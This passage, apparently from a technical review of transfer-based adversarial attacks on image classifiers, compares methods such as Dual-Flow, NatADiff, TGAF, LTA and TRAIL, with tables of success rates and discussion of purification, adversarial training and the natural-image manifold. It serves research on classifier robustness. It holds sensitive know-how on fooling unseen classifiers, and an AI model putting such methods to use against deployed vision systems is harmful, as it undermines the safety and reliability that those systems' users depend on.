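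|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | iterative | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Logit | iterative | 99.6% | 3.2% | 95.7% | 9.9% |
| SU | iterative | 99.6% | 4.3% | 95.1% | 12.8% |
| C-GSP | trained generator | 93.4% | 51.1% | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | trained generator | 96.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| Dual-Flow | trained diffusion model | 90.1% | 74.0% | 92.4% | 70.8% |

MIM is PGD with a running average of the gradients. It nearly always hits the target on its surrogate and almost never on another network. Dual-Flow has the lowest white-box rates in the table and the highest black-box rates, so success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. Dual-Flow also did better than CGNC on a larger set, all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averaged 73.0% and CGNC 54.1%.

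SU, the best iterative attack here, dates from 2023. Newer iterative attacks may well do better when given a target, so 4.3% and 12.8% are probably not the highest success rates iterative attacks can reach.

### Why training a generator helps

An iterative attack optimises one photograph at a time, so it can exploit any quirk of the surrogate near that photograph. The gradient of the usual loss also fades once the surrogate assigns the target a high probability. The Logit attack raises the target's raw score, and the gradient of that score doesn't fade in this way, which may be why the attack transfers better than MIM.

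A generator is a network $G_\theta$ that takes a photograph and a target class and outputs the perturbation in one pass. Training adjusts its weights over many photographs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde y}\big[-\log p_s(\tilde y \mid x + G_\theta(x,\tilde y))\big], \qquad \|G_\theta(x,\tilde y)\|_\infty \le r.$$

A pattern that works only with the stripes of one tiger fails on a photograph of a bus. Training on many photographs therefore favours patterns that the surrogate classifies as the target on almost any background, and other networks are more likely to classify those patterns the same way. NatADiff's averaging over image transforms relies on much the same idea.

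Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attribute the poor transfer of targeted attacks to reliance on the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from network to network. Their generator, TTP, matches the surrogate's outputs for perturbed photographs with its outputs for 1,300 photographs of the target class, instead of using the class loss. It does the same with rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a pixel limit of 16/255, the target hit rate on DenseNet-121 was 1.4% for PGD, 19.4% for the best iterative attack, and 81.6% for TTP.

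However, the older generator GAP reached 71.7% in the same test using the ordinary class loss. Most of the gain in that test came from training on many photographs, so class boundaries can't be the main obstacle there. Class boundaries matter more with a weaker surrogate such as VGG-19, where GAP reached 16.2% on DenseNet-121 and TTP reached 45.8%.

Attacks that optimise one image at a time can also succeed. M-Attack and its successors work this way against vision-language models and often hit the target. But they use several CLIP models at once to match crops of the photograph to a picture of the target, whereas the iterative attacks in the Dual-Flow table had only one classifier and a class name.

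### How Dual-Flow works

Dual-Flow describes the diffusion model by a velocity $v(x_t, t)$, which gives the direction and speed at which an image changes as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The first flow uses the pretrained model with an empty prompt and carries the photograph a quarter of the way to noise, in six steps of size $\Delta$:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\, v_\phi(x_t, t).$$

This is close to DDIM inversion. The second flow returns along a different path, using a copy of the model with extra LoRA weights and a prompt such as "a photo of a toilet paper":

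$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, \tilde y).$$

If the second flow had the same weights and an empty prompt, it would roughly restore the photograph. With the new weights and prompt it produces an image $x'_0$ with a similar layout and colours but much of the target's appearance. The last step clips every colour value to the permitted range around the original:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \min\{\max\{x'_0,\; x - r\},\; x + r\}.$$

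For example, if a colour value was 100 and the second flow returns 180, the clip reduces it to 116. If the flow returns 90, the value stays at 90.

At every step of the second flow during training, the surrogate classifies a clipped estimate of the finished image, and the new weights are updated to make the target more probable. Values beyond the limit contribute no gradient, so the model learns to work within the limit. Each step also starts from the point the model has just reached, as it does in an actual attack, and this makes a large difference. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, variants that instead trained on images with random noise added at a random level averaged only 14.9% and 33.0% on the black-box networks. The usual training with an added penalty for leaving the original path gave 56.1%.

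After training, the attack needs no surrogate gradients. Chen, Sun and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier diffusion attacks, which optimise each image separately.

### What the clip costs and what it protects

Without the final clip, the six unseen networks assigned an average of 94% of the Inception-v3 images to the target, with a range of 88% to 97%. The pixel limit therefore lowers the average by about 20 points. But the unclipped images look so much like the target class that people might well name the target too. Many could be flipped-class images, in which case the 94% would mostly measure how well the networks recognise the target class, toilet paper. A paper on an unrestricted attack could report such a number as transfer if nobody checked the images. Clipping removes most of this doubt because it keeps each image close to a photograph whose class is known.

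Dual-Flow's perturbations still contain a recognisable picture of the target. Chen, Sun and colleagues stretched the perturbations to the full brightness range and fed them to the six networks as images. The networks classified 72% of Dual-Flow's perturbations as the target, but only 14% of CGNC's, which consist mostly of small repeated patterns. An attack can therefore add features of the target class within a pixel limit, although NatADiff's boundary guidance adds them without one.

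Dual-Flow leads CGNC partly because it has more capacity. In the main test, one model handled all eight targets. When each target got its own fine-tuned model, CGNC rose from 52.8% to 70.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and Dual-Flow rose from 74.0% to 76.8%, so the gap shrank from 21 points to 7. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it shrank from 12 points to about 4. (The paper gives an average of 76.1% for the single-target Dual-Flow, but the six rates beside it average 73.2%.) A large pretrained diffusion model seems to help mainly because it can store several targets at once.

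Dual-Flow also did well on six networks with more robust training, two of them adversarially trained. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it hit the target about 62% of the time, compared with 28.6% for CGNC and 1.4% for SU. Adversarial training can still help against targeted perturbations, though. In Naseer and colleagues' tests at 16/255, TTP with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate hit the target 73% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary data augmentation. On two versions trained on small max-norm attacks, it did so only 4.6% and 0.6% of the time. This protection weakens against stronger attacks. With four ResNets as surrogates and a limit of 32/255, the two rates rose to 70% and 34%.

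### TGAF and Latent Transfer Attack

Two further attacks combine a generative model with some kind of pixel limit. In one, from *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model supplies only a representation of the target. The 2026 AAAI version of the paper calls this attack TGAF.

Liu, Peng and colleagues observed that hiding the buttons of a trench coat made ResNet-152 label it a lab coat, and that adding more patches with sea lion features raised the network's probability for "sea lion". They conclude that a perturbation needs complete features of the target and plenty of them. CGNC describes the target to its generator with a CLIP text vector, which has no spatial layout, and its perturbations for "barometer" lack the pointer and the scale.

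TGAF instead uses Stable Diffusion 2 to turn the class name into a latent array of size 4×64×64. A small network combines this array with features of the photograph and outputs an array $o$. The perturbation is $r\tanh(o)$, and since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no value can exceed the limit $r$. During training, TGAF also blanks two random blocks of the perturbation, which forces the generator to put effective features in the remaining areas.

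In the 2025 tests, which used the same dataset, limit and number of targets as Dual-Flow's, TGAF averaged 68.9% on the six black-box networks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 64.3% with ResNet-152, better than CGNC but 5 to 6 points below Dual-Flow. The diffusion model explains only part of the improvement over CGNC. With CLIP text vectors in place of the diffusion latents, TGAF still averaged 62.7% from Inception-v3, so about 10 of its 16 extra points had other causes, such as the blanking. From ResNet-152, the same change lowered the average to 59.9%, so the latents account for most of the 6-point gain there.

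Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use neither a target class nor any denoising. Their attack, LTA, encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and optimises the latent code $z$ directly:

$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T}\big[\log p_s(y \mid \mathcal{T}(D(z)))\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{|D(z)_i - x_i| - r,\; 0\}.$$

The first term lowers the probability of the true class, averaged over random resizing and cropping $\mathcal T$. The second penalises the amount by which the change in each of the $n$ colour values exceeds $r = 16/255$. LTA also blurs the change to the latent code slightly every ten steps.

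The limit in LTA is soft and has little effect in practice, so LTA is effectively an unrestricted attack. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 10. If every colour value exceeded the limit by 10/255, the penalty would be $10 \times 10/255 \approx 0.39$, while making the true class ten times less probable lowers the first term of the loss by 2.3. Exceeding the limit can therefore reduce the total loss. A true limit of 16/255 guarantees a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 24 dB, but LTA's images average 22.3 dB with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.8 dB with VGG-16. When Shaar and colleagues varied the limit between 4/255 and 32/255, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%.

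### Better pixel-limited baselines

The LTA paper compares DiffAttack with recent iterative attacks. The table shows misclassification rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over eight other networks. The last column comes from a small study in which eight people saw 50 images per method and said whether each was original or modified.

| Attack | Misclassified | LPIPS | FID | Judged original |
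|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 46.2% | 0.32 | 96 | 19.2% |
| P2FA (2025) | 81.3% | 0.23 | 121 | 11.5% |
| BFA (2024) | 82.2% | 0.27 | 111 | – |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 0.12 | 49 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 88.7% | 0.23 | 97 | 19.0% |

In its own paper, DiffAttack slightly outperformed the best pixel-limited attack, but here it is 36 points behind BFA. The attacked classifiers differ between the papers, but most of the change probably comes from stronger competing attacks. DiffAttack still has a clear advantage in appearance. People took more than half of its images for originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs and about one in nine of P2FA's images, so staying within a pixel limit of this size doesn't make a change invisible.

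P2FA and BFA are untargeted here, so the table can't show how well they would do in Dual-Flow's test. The same is true of MFAA, another iterative attack from 2025, which averaged well below P2FA.

Collins and colleagues compare NatADiff with much weaker attacks. The only pixel-limited ones are PGD and AutoAttack, and both aim to break the network whose gradients they use. They attribute the poor transfer of both to the small pockets of adversarial images near photographs, which need not be in the same places for different architectures. That is a fair account of PGD, but Dual-Flow, CGNC and TGAF also stay near photographs and transfer well. The comparison shows that NatADiff transfers better than attacks not built for transfer, but not that it transfers better than pixel-limited attacks in general.

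We can roughly compare NatADiff with the pixel-limited attacks by their target hit rates on Inception-v3. The first version of the NatADiff paper used random targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while the pixel-limited attacks used the eight fixed targets and ResNet-152.

| Attack | Pixel limit | Target hit rate on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | none | 0.2% |
| MIM | 16/255 | 0.5% |
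| SU | 16/255 | 12.4% |
| NatADiff | none | 18.7% |
| CGNC | 16/255 | 53.4% |
| TGAF | 16/255 | 62.6% |
| Dual-Flow | 16/255 | 69.6% |

On these figures, plain guidance does as badly as MIM, and NatADiff falls between the best iterative attack and the trained generators. NatADiff's 18.7% success rate also includes some images in which people see the target. The different surrogates and targets could have raised or lowered its result considerably, but the 35-point gap to CGNC seems too large for them to explain entirely. NatADiff's advantages are that it needs no training in advance and can target any class that Stable Diffusion can generate.

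### A query-based study that reran the transfer attacks

In November 2026, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* tested eight transfer attacks on the same eleven classifiers. None of the results show how often a classifier chose the attacker's target class. Each victim's rate is averaged over attacks that used the other networks as surrogates. The table converts accuracy to misclassification and gives the time per image on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate or victim.

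| Attack | Misclassified | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM, pixel-limited | 55.7% | 94.0 | 0.09 |
| S²I-FGSM, pixel-limited | 58.1% | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| DiffAttack | 60.6% | 65.4 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 64.8 | 115.3 |
| NatADiff | 65.7% | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| APA, skip gradient | 72.0% | 65.2 | 87.3 |
| APA, checkpointing | 82.3% | 72.0 | 82.9 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, 360 queries | 78.7% | 59.4 | 10.3 |

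(The eighth, the recolouring attack NCF, caused errors on 41.6%. For untouched photographs the figure was 10.6%.)

S²I-FGSM, a pixel-limited attack from 2022, comes within 4 points of DiffAttack and ACA and within 8 of NatADiff. The gap with NatADiff may not be real, because generated images have a higher baseline error rate. If that rate is 28%, as for ResNet-50 in VENOM's tests, the corrected rates are about 52% for NatADiff and 53% for S²I-FGSM. Only APA clearly transfers better than the pixel-limited attacks in this test, though the diffusion attacks do look better by FID. The study doesn't state the pixel limits for PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM, so it is hard to tell how strong those attacks were.

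Latent-ZOsignSGD, the last attack in the table, doesn't rely on transfer. It inverts a photograph through 5 of 20 DDIM steps and then, before and after each denoising step, tries small random changes $u_k$ to the latent code. Let $S$ be the log-probability that the victim gives to its most probable wrong class. With $q$ trials of size $\eta$, the attack estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(z + \eta u_k) - S(z)\big]\,u_k.$$

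The estimate moves toward changes that raise $S$ and away from changes that lower it. There are six rounds of at most 60 queries each, for a maximum of 360. Doubling the number of queries raised the misclassification rate to 87.9% and barely changed the FID.

This comparison favours the query attack, which uses the victim's output probabilities, while the others use no information from the victim. An attacker who can get those probabilities has little reason to depend on a surrogate for untargeted attacks. If they are unavailable, APA has the best rate in the table, at 82.3%.

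The study also guided denoising with the name of a wrong class, somewhat as NatADiff does. Alone, this left ResNet-50's accuracy at 85.2%. Adding it to the query steps lowered accuracy from 20.8% to 14.2%. The guidance covered only the last five steps and used whichever wrong class was most probable, so it is a weaker test of target features than NatADiff's boundary guidance. Still, the results fit the finding that boundary guidance supplied only about a quarter of NatADiff's gain over plain guidance.

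### How much the computing time differs

In the table above, ACA takes almost 100 times as long per image as S²I-FGSM. With that much time, an iterative attack could use more surrogates, more transforms or several restarts, but nobody has tested how far this would close the remaining gaps.

Running times from different papers are almost useless for comparing the speed of these attacks, because the papers used different graphics cards. DiffAttack took 10.9 seconds on a newer Blackwell card, 18.3 on the L40, and 68.4 on the older V100 that Shaar and colleagues used. NatADiff took about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 in Collins and colleagues' own experiments and 90 on the L40. On the V100, LTA took 38.1 seconds, P2FA 22.7 and BFA 2.2, although BFA transferred about as well as P2FA.

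Dual-Flow, a trained generator, runs only 12 diffusion steps per image but first needs 50,000 training steps. If training took 24 hours and each attack then took one second, the average time per image, including training, would be about 87 seconds for 1,000 images and less than two seconds for 100,000. NatADiff is therefore a better choice for making a single tiger labeled "toilet paper", while a trained generator is better for attacking a whole dataset with the same few targets.

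### What a fair comparison would need

Attacks have to be compared using the same surrogate, because the choice of surrogate can change the result as much as the choice of method. SU's target hit rate tripled when ResNet-152 replaced Inception-v3 as the surrogate. For TTP, adding three more ResNets to the ResNet-50 surrogate raised the hit rate on DenseNet-121 from 81.6% to 94.4%.

The choice of target classes also affects success rates. Naseer and colleagues tested their generators with 10 targets and then with 100, drawn from all parts of ImageNet. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP's success rate fell from 81.6% to 77.5%, and GAP's fell from 71.7% to 58.1%. Results for eight fixed classes are therefore likely to look somewhat better than those for random classes, and similar classes would be easier still.

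An attack should count as successful only if the classifier predicts the target class, and every attack should start from the same images. The second condition is hard to meet with NatADiff, which doesn't start from a photograph. One solution is to generate an ordinary picture from the same prompt and random noise, then run the pixel-limited attacks on that picture. All the attacks would then start with the same share of ambiguous and badly drawn tigers, and the victim classifiers' errors on the unattacked pictures would be a common baseline.

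The hardest thing to match across attacks is how much people notice. A fixed limit such as 16/255 suits only one family of attacks, and LPIPS and FID don't measure whether an image still shows its true class. People would have to answer two separate questions about images from every attack: what they see, with "both classes" as a possible answer, and whether the picture looks altered. The comparison could then count an image as a success only if people see the true class and not the target, and compare attacks at settings where their images look altered to people equally often. NatADiff's human study covered only the first question, and LTA's covered only the second.

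Finally, each attack should get the same computing time, including training, on the same hardware. The simplest way to begin would be to add NatADiff, APA, a human check and a time limit to Dual-Flow's test, which already fixes the surrogates, targets, starting photographs and success measure. Testing APA's targeted version would be especially informative because APA transfers best without a target.

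## Does staying close to natural images help an attack transfer?

Looking natural is neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to transfer. Images made with plain guidance are statistically closer to ImageNet photographs than NatADiff's are, but they barely transfer. Dual-Flow has the highest target hit rates, even though it adds a faint picture of the target that no ordinary photograph would contain. There is still a good argument that naturalness should help.

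The *natural-image manifold* is the small region of all possible pixel arrays in which realistic images lie. Suppose that training photographs of toilet paper usually show white bathroom tiles. Two classifiers trained separately on them may both learn to associate tiles with toilet paper, and then mislabel a tiger in a tiled room as toilet paper. But no training photograph shows a tiger with carefully optimised speckle, so a classifier's response to speckle depends on arbitrary details of its architecture and training. On this argument, an attack that leaves the manifold would mostly find mistakes peculiar to the surrogate, whereas one that stays on it would have to use mistakes that many classifiers share.

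### Shared errors on real photographs

The best evidence for shared mistakes is ImageNet-A. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs. They then limited how often the same confusion could recur, which left 1,452, and graduate students picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs.

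Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of the usual photographs of these classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 was right about 2% of the time, ResNet-152 6.1%, and the transformer DeiT-B 28.2%, although none of them was used to filter the images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would label about 90% of the images correctly.

The researchers who built ImageNet-A looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs and concluded that networks often rely on an object's surroundings. For example, networks associated leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and feeders with hummingbirds. These habits seem to come from the ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 that learned to recognise scenes before training on ImageNet got 1.56% of ImageNet-A right, no better than the 2.17% of one trained on ImageNet alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes adversarial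 attacks as the worst case for one particular model, but ImageNet-A as a set of worst-case natural images.

ImageNet-A is weaker evidence for targeted attacks. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) defines transfer for this dataset as an unseen model doing not significantly better than the model used for filtering. By that standard, DeiT-B's 28.2% is only partial transfer. The definition also doesn't require two classifiers to give the same wrong label, while a targeted attack transfers only if the second classifier gives the label the attacker chose.

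Large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds, as well as misleading cues, may make the photographs hard to classify. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) raised this possibility in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* and used object detection to reduce the background's influence. A detector built on the classifier EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95% accuracy, well above the classifier alone. A cluttered background can make every classifier fail without biasing any of them toward a particular class.

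Real photographs can be atypical. The FID between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation photographs is 50.4, compared with 0.99 between the validation and test photographs. An attack's images can therefore have a low FID against ImageNet without including the unusual scenes in which classifiers make the same errors.

### On and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the other half of the argument, that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they built a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They then ran PGD on test images and searched for the valid letter image nearest to each result. This was nearly always the original image, which means the attack had moved away from the manifold at almost a right angle.

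There is a simple reason to expect this. Let $g(x)$ be the loss of a classifier that has learned its task well, so that $g$ is close to zero everywhere on the manifold. Along any path $x(s)$ that stays on the manifold, $g$ doesn't change, and therefore

$$0 = \frac{d}{ds}\, g(x(s)) = \nabla g(x)\cdot x'(s).$$

If the loss is uniformly low across the manifold of natural images, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. But this assumption fails where the classifier misclassifies natural images, because the loss there is high. An on-manifold attack has to find these images.

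Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial images by training a generator for each class and changing its latent code by at most 0.3 per entry. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the attack made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones. When the researchers increased the classifier's training set from 250 images to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

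This is a reason to doubt that a better image model will make attacks stronger. If the model matched the manifold of natural images perfectly, an attack that stayed on it could exploit only the errors a classifier would make on real photographs, and a good classifier makes few of those. Even fewer would produce a randomly chosen target class. For example, ResNet-50 may never have classified a photograph of a tiger as "toilet paper".

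Stutz and colleagues' transfer test is the closest thing here to a direct test of the manifold argument. They trained a separate network on 10,000 images, used it to make both kinds of adversarial image, and tried them on other networks, counting only images that both networks had originally classified correctly. Success fell sharply for both kinds, so on-manifold errors were often specific to one network too. On the digits and clothing, success dropped in some cases from at least 80% to 10% or less.

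The test used small networks and 28×28-pixel images and was meant to study test error, not to compare the two kinds of attack at equal strength, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for on-manifold images on ImageNet. Off-manifold errors can still transfer, since Liu and colleagues' untargeted pixel changes fooled other networks most of the time.

### Leaving one class and entering another

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, predict that an untargeted attack will transfer better if it moves the image out of the distribution of its true class, because every classifier has trouble with unfamiliar images. They predict that a targeted attack will transfer better if it moves the image into the distribution of the target class. Only the targeted attack therefore moves the image toward natural images,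 and these belong to a different class from the original.

Their method fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient matches the gradient of the log data distribution, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$. As in classifier guidance, this gradient is the sum of a classifier's gradient and the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. An ordinary attack uses only the classifier's gradient, while the fine-tuned surrogate also provides some of the score information that a diffusion model would. Repeated steps toward the target class then resemble sampling an image of that class, within a limit on how much the pixels can change.

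In one example with a limit of 32/255, the perturbation that turned a tree frog into "corn" looked recognisably like corn. Zhu and colleagues report improving targeted success by up to 40% over the best earlier method. A detector for unfamiliar images placed their untargeted images further outside the ImageNet distribution than PGD's, so their untargeted attack transferred better by making images less natural. Their targeted attack fits the manifold argument better, but a frog with the texture of corn isn't a natural picture of a frog or of corn. The gain could come from the added features of corn instead.

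### TRAIL and the case against a fixed image model

A diffusion model trained on natural images tends to pull other images back toward natural ones. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that this works against the attack. They think ideal adversarial images have their own distribution, whose images look natural but also contain many features that push classifiers toward an error. Training on natural images alone doesn't teach a model to add those features.

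They start from the usual pixel-limited attack and write its size penalty as a probability:

$$-\log p_s(\tilde y \mid x+\delta) + \lambda\|\delta\| = -\log p_s(\tilde y \mid x+\delta) - \log e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}.$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}$ acts like a prior belief about the perturbation $\delta$. It depends only on size, so it gives equal weight to speckle and stripes of equal norm, and the surrogate alone determines which features are added. A diffusion model is a better prior because it gives more weight to features found in real images. Xue and colleagues draw on a theoretical result that perturbations transfer when they contain a dense mixture of *robust features*, roughly those that stay informative under small changes to the image.

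TRAIL therefore retrains the diffusion model for each photograph. It encodes the photograph, adds noise for 8 of 80 steps, and denoises under adversarial guidance to get an image $x_\theta$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the noise predictor to minimise

$$\alpha \log p_s(y \mid x_\theta) + \beta\, d(x_\theta, x),$$

where $d$ is the pixel distance from the photograph. (The printed formula for the first term has the opposite sign, but the text makes the intention clear.) After 100 such updates, the adapted model makes the final image, again with guidance. To save memory, each update stops the denoising at a random step and jumps directly to the clean-image estimate, so the gradient passes through the noise predictor only once.

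The table shows average misclassification rates on seven black-box networks.

| Attack | MobileNet-v2 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 46.9% | 48.9% | 45.4% |
| ACA | 58.1% | 63.3% | 61.1% |
| DiffAttack | 62.3% | 67.3% | 61.7% |
| TRAIL | 75.3% | 75.1% | 65.8% |

TRAIL clearly transfers better than DiffAttack and ACA when the surrogate is convolutional, and somewhat better when it is ViT-B. It also transfers well to models trained on much more data than ImageNet. CLIP, choosing among 1,000 labels, misclassified 70.4% of TRAIL's images made with ResNet-50, compared with 56.3% of ACA's and 30.6% of the original photographs. LLaVA, which only had to judge whether an image belonged to its true class, was wrong about 25.1% of TRAIL's images, 22.0% of ACA's and 6.9% of the originals.

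These results don't establish the explanation. The main experiments never compare TRAIL with the same guidance on an unadapted model, so they can't show how much the adaptation contributes. No term in the loss rewards features that several classifiers share, and the noise predictor has far more adjustable values than a latent code, so the attack could overfit the surrogate more easily. Xue and colleagues derive their argument for a chosen target class but test only untargeted attacks.

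Attacks that rely on shared features should also transfer between architectures, but the results are mixed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ViT-B misclassified 48.4% of TRAIL's images and 59.3% of ACA's. With ViT-B as the surrogate, TRAIL did worse than DiffAttack (52.8% against 58.8%) on Swin-B, another transformer.

APA also makes the explanation less certain. It fine-tunes the diffusion model only to reproduce the photograph, yet its attacks transferred much better than ACA's. Adapting the model to each photograph may therefore help whether or not the adaptation includes the attack.

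TRAIL shows that an attack can improve after its image model moves away from the distribution of ordinary photographs. When Xue and colleagues varied the number of noising steps from 2 to 10, more steps raised the success rate but made the images less similar to the originals.

### What purification removes

Purification is another way to test the manifold argument. A method such as *DiffPure* adds noise to an image and then removes it, which should pull the image back toward the manifold. This should eliminate errors that depend on leaving the manifold, but not errors on it.

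A simplified case shows what the denoiser actually keeps. Suppose that some feature of natural images has variance $v$ and a bell-shaped distribution, and that the defence adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the original then keeps a fraction

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

of any change the attacker made to that feature. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a change in overall colour with $v = 0.04$ keeps 80% of its size, while speckle with $v = 0.0001$ keeps only 1%. Purification therefore preserves changes in directions in which natural images vary a lot. But the result need not be natural. A blue tiger can survive too, because blue is common in photographs.

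Collins and colleagues ran DiffPure on images made with ResNet-50. All the rates below count any misclassification.

| Attack | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | Other eight before | Other eight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 23.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| NCF | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
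| Plain guidance, random targets | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| NatADiff, random targets | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, similar targets | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

After purification, the surrogate, ResNet-50, misclassifies images from PGD, AutoAttack and plain guidance no more often than the other networks do. Purification has removed whatever made these images work on the surrogate. The results for image transforms also suggested that plain guidance relies on a faint pattern tuned to ResNet-50.

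Purification also causes errors. Before purification, the eight other networks misclassified PGD's images about as rarely as untouched photographs, so the defence must cause almost all of the increase in error rate from 7.3% to 22.4%. Collins and colleagues don't report results for purified photographs that weren't attacked, but PGD's black-box results are a reasonable substitute and suggest a baseline of about 22%. The baseline for generated images is probably higher, because plain guidance barely transfers, yet its images cause errors 35% of the time after purification.

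After correction using these baselines, NatADiff with random targets has an estimated success rate of about 33% on ResNet-50 after purification, compared with roughly 50% for ACA and 60% for NCF. NatADiff's figure would be somewhat higher if plain guidance still has some effect after purification. NatADiff is therefore much harder to purify than plain guidance, as expected from the manifold argument, but a large part of its success on the surrogate still comes from something that DiffPure removes.

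NCF is the main difficulty for the argument. It only recolours a photograph and adds no features of a target class, yet it survives best on ResNet-50, and the error rate on the other networks rises by 27 points after purification. Collins and colleagues suspect that odd colours push an image into improbable regions once the defence adds noise, so the denoiser can't recover the original. If so, an image can survive purification because it is unnatural. Dai and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their badly degraded untargeted images survived purification far more often than their cleaner targeted ones.

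Xue and colleagues also report a high success rate for TRAIL after DiffPure, 77.4% on MobileNet-v2. But DiffAttack reached 72.1% in the same test, and even SAE, an older attack that shifts hue and saturation, reached 55.3%. They too give no results for photographs that were purified but not attacked. Part of each rate is probably due to MobileNet-v2 misclassifying purified images even without an attack.

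### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training uses attacks that make only limited changes to pixels, so it should help against off-manifold perturbations but do little to reduce errors on natural images. The second prediction holds for real photographs. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-A, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right 1.68% of the time, slightly less often than a normally trained ResNet-50.

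For diffusion attacks, the results depend on the attack and on how the victim was trained. In the last column, Collins and colleagues' victim is an adversarially trained Inception network, and Xue and colleagues' victims are two versions of Inception-v3 trained on attacks against several networks.

| Attack | Surrogate | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff, random targets | ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 58.9% |
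| ACA | ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| DiffAttack | ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| NCF | MobileNet-v2 | 48.5% | 31.3%, 33.0% |
| ACA | MobileNet-v2 | 66.5% | 58.6%, 61.9% |
| DiffAttack | MobileNet-v2 | 69.1% | 60.1%, 63.2% |
| TRAIL | MobileNet-v2 | 81.3% | 64.5%, 66.0% |

Adversarial training gives less protection in Xue and colleagues' tests than it appears to. Ordinary Inception-v3 misclassified 19.9% of the original photographs. The first adversarially trained version misclassified only 11.5% of SAE's attacked images, so its error rate on the originals was probably no higher than that. About 8 points of the difference between the two networks therefore existed before any attack, which accounts for most of the gap for ACA and DiffAttack. TRAIL's gap is 15 to 17 points, so adversarial training seems to block part of TRAIL's extra transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this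 extra transfer comes entirely from robust features.

NatADiff's success rate barely drops on the adversarially trained network, as expected if the attack works like a natural error. But ACA's barely drops there either, and the high error rates on unattacked Stable Diffusion images may hide some of the effect. Other adversarially trained networks might also give a different result, since two of them almost completely resisted Naseer and colleagues' generator at a pixel limit where it fooled an ordinary network.

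### The exception with ViT-H

If naturalness drove transfer, NatADiff's best-looking images should also transfer best. The table shows its six main runs, with the FID against ImageNet photographs.

| Surrogate | Target class | Misclassified by the other eight | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50 | similar | 64.3% | 51.4 |
| Inception-v3 | random | 49.8% | 66.6 |
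| Inception-v3 | similar | 63.4% | 50.5 |
| ViT-H | random | 70.0% | 88.0 |
| ViT-H | similar | 66.0% | 53.9 |

The images made with ViT-H and random targets look worst and cause the most errors, though their published average of 73.2% includes ViT-H itself. Collins and colleagues explain that ViT-H separates unrelated classes well, so it is hard for the diffusion model to produce a realistic image that ViT-H assigns to the target. The resulting images contain visible artefacts, which they say inflate the success rate.

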